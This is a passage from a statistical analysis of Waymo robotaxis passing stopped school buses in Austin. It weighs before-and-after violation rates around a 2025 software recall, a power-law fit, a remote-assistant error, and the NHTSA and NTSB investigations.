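| Rollout left out | 14 in 56 days | 6 in 64 days | 0.38 (0.12 to 1.0) | 0.03 |

The first two rows differ only in where the five violations from the rollout are counted. Patched and unpatched cars were on the road together during those eight school days, and nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA knows which kind passed the buses. Excluding the rollout is the fairest option with public data, and it gives a ratio of 0.38 with an interval that just includes 1.

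The recall date, 10 December, is a useful check on the method because Waymo installed no update that day. It had finished updating the cars more than three weeks earlier, and the recall was the formal notice. Comparing the incident rates before and after the recall date still gives a p-value of 0.03, because most of the earlier period had a high rate wherever the dividing date is placed. A low p-value at a given date is therefore poor evidence that a change made on that date lowered the rate.

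The timing of the later violations also raises doubts about how much the November update helped. Four of the six occurred in the 19 school days between the end of the rollout and the winter break, a rate of 0.21 a day, close to the 0.25 a day before the rollout began. Only two occurred in the next 45 school days. With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance (the p-value is about 0.07, which overstates the evidence because the split was chosen after seeing the dates). But we would also expect this pattern if something Waymo did in December or January reduced violations more than the update did. In early December, Waymo collected data in a four-hour test using seven buses and a car park lent by the district.

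Two other explanations for the fall, regression to the mean and fewer encounters with buses, look weaker. Some regression to the mean is possible because Waymo developed its fix after noticing more of these events in October. But at least five violations followed in the 13 school days from the decision to the end of the rollout, so the high rate was evidently not confined to the period that prompted the fix. There is also no sign that Waymos met fewer buses. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road at school bus times, and it was expanding in Austin. If encounters per school day had risen by half, the ratio of 0.32 would be 0.21 when measured per encounter.

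### Fitting the power law

The dates are good enough for a grouped fit. The 25 violations up to 9 March fall into five periods, and the estimate of β is 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.19. An approximate 95 per cent interval for β, calculated on the logarithmic scale, runs from 0.39 to 1.2. Because this interval includes 1, the curve alone gives no clear evidence of improvement.

| Period | School days | Violations | Power law expects |
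|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 29 October | 51 | 12 | 13.4 |
| 30 October to 5 November | 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 6 to 17 November | 8 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 18 November to 19 December | 19 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 January to 9 March | 45 | 2 | 6.4 |

(Two of the violations could belong in the first row instead of the second, if the district found them late.) The curve fits poorly because it has to decline from the first day of school, while the actual rate seems to have risen into November and then dropped. A steady decline is the wrong shape because, according to Waymo, one software release introduced the fault and a later one fixed it, though the fix may have been incomplete.

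### Two statements about the same record

In mid-January the district said violations were continuing despite the update and the recall. Waymo replied that it had "seen material improvement in our performance since our software update" (The Independent, *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a rate can fall by two-thirds without reaching zero.

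At that point, the Austin counts supported the district's position but not Waymo's. By 13 January there had been five violations in the 26 school days since the rollout, compared with 19 in the 64 school days before it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.65, with an interval of 0.19 to 1.8 and a p-value of 0.27. Waymo may have had better evidence, since it knows how many stopped buses its cars met and how they behaved each time, but it didn't publish any. The counts supported the company's statement only after eight more weeks with only one more violation.

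In its earlier letter of 20 November, the district went beyond its evidence when it said the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed was fair, since five violations had followed a letter of reassurance. But all five happened during the rollout, and only three school days had passed since it ended, so few that having no violations would have been unremarkable even at the old rate.

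Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo made a stronger claim in December, that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. By January the district had issued more than 7,000 tickets in the school year, and 24 of them, or about 0.3 per cent, went to Waymo. Waymos did better than the average driver if they made up more than 0.3 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and worse if they made up less. Nobody has published that share, so the public record can't settle the claim.

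### One fault among several

The recall covers a fault involving the software features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change to how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on. The fix keeps the software from prioritizing getting out of the bus's way over staying stopped.

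Waymo linked 12 tickets to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 were from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. The district's record starts in the first week of school, before Waymo had broadly deployed the faulty release, so some of the seven probably had other causes.

If the update removed this fault completely and did nothing else, we would expect about seven violations in the next 64 school days, because other causes had produced seven in the previous 64. There were six. The patch may therefore have worked exactly as Waymo described and still left much of the problem unsolved. The same counts fit an update that removed two-thirds of every kind of violation (the release did include other changes to behaviour around buses), or one that only partly fixed its target. To tell which explanation is right, an analyst would need to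 know the cause of each later violation, but so far the public has a detailed account of only one.

That one is the violation of 12 January. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in unclear situations. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

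The November fix could hardly have prevented this, because the car wasn't acting on an assumption that it was in the way. A different patch might have prevented it by making the car stay put whenever its own sensors detect a possible stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, or by requiring a second person to confirm a "No". Better recognition of the bus's signals might have made the question unnecessary.

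Dropping this violation as human error would lower the after-patch count to five and the ratio to 0.26. But the same rule would then have to apply to the first 19 violations, and nobody has published how many of those involved a remote assistant. Removing such cases only from the later period would bias the comparison in the patch's favor.

### Why the vehicle is the wrong unit

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and at most 25 of them committed the 25 violations up to 9 March, so more than 99 per cent of the fleet had no violations in Austin. If all the vehicles were equally exposed and the violations occurred at random, about 3,042 would still have none, so the high share is not evidence of an immune group.

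The cars were not equally exposed. Many worked in Phoenix, Los Angeles or the San Francisco Bay Area and never encountered an Austin school bus. A zero-inflated model fitted to the whole fleet would estimate the share of such cars from the pattern of repeat violations, but Waymo could look up where each car was. The estimate would also give no information about the patch, because a car in Phoenix had the same fault as one in Austin and would presumably have made the same mistake if moved there.

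Restricting the data to Austin's cars removes most of these structural zeros, but it doesn't make the vehicle a better unit of analysis. If Austin had 200 cars, for example, about 176 should have no violations by chance alone, and one or two should have more than one. Since all the cars run the same software, a car with two violations would probably just have driven near more schools.

District police compared Waymo with individual drivers. About 98 per cent of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning", the district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune. Treating the whole fleet as one driver makes sense when asking whether Waymo improves after violations, because a software correction reaches every car. But it also makes the 98 per cent figure a poor benchmark, because the Austin fleet as a whole encounters many more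 stopped buses in a semester than the few that one person does.

Using cities as the unit of analysis is difficult because a count of zero is hard to interpret. It may mean only that nobody has checked for violations. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025 and no documented ones in Los Angeles. Austin also had no documented violations until the school district went back through its footage.

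### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after the Atlanta incident. On 6 November 2026 it replaced that investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

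In Austin the opposite is true, with 19 violations before the rollout ended and seven known ones after. But NHTSA counts any alleged pass in the United States that Waymo knows of, ticketed or not, even if the bus was only starting to extend its stop arm. If its count includes all of Austin's first 19, it must also include at least 20 later incidents, at least 13 of which don't appear in Austin's record. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the totals are confidential. The published summary lists only eight tickets from the Austin district.

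The rate may have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the later period may be longer. On Austin's calendar, the school year had 64 days up to the end of the rollout and about 116 after it. If NHTSA's count covered that year, a constant rate would put 64 per cent of incidents after the fix, and the rate could have dropped by up to 45 per cent with most incidents still coming later. If the fleet grew, the drop could have been even larger. The majority is evidence against the fix having ended nearly all incidents nationwide, unless Waymo or NHTSA became much better at finding them.

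Waymo answered the query by saying it had received no school bus tickets since March. If that is right, and Austin's cameras worked as before, Waymos had seven violations in roughly 170 school days after the rollout. That rate would be about 0.14 times the earlier one, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.34 for the ratio. This would be a large improvement in Austin, but a year is long enough for many software releases, and the ratio measures all of them together.

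The NTSB is still investigating the Austin violations and had not announced a probable cause by early December 2026. When it opened the case in January, it expected a detailed report to take one to two years, according to School Bus Fleet.
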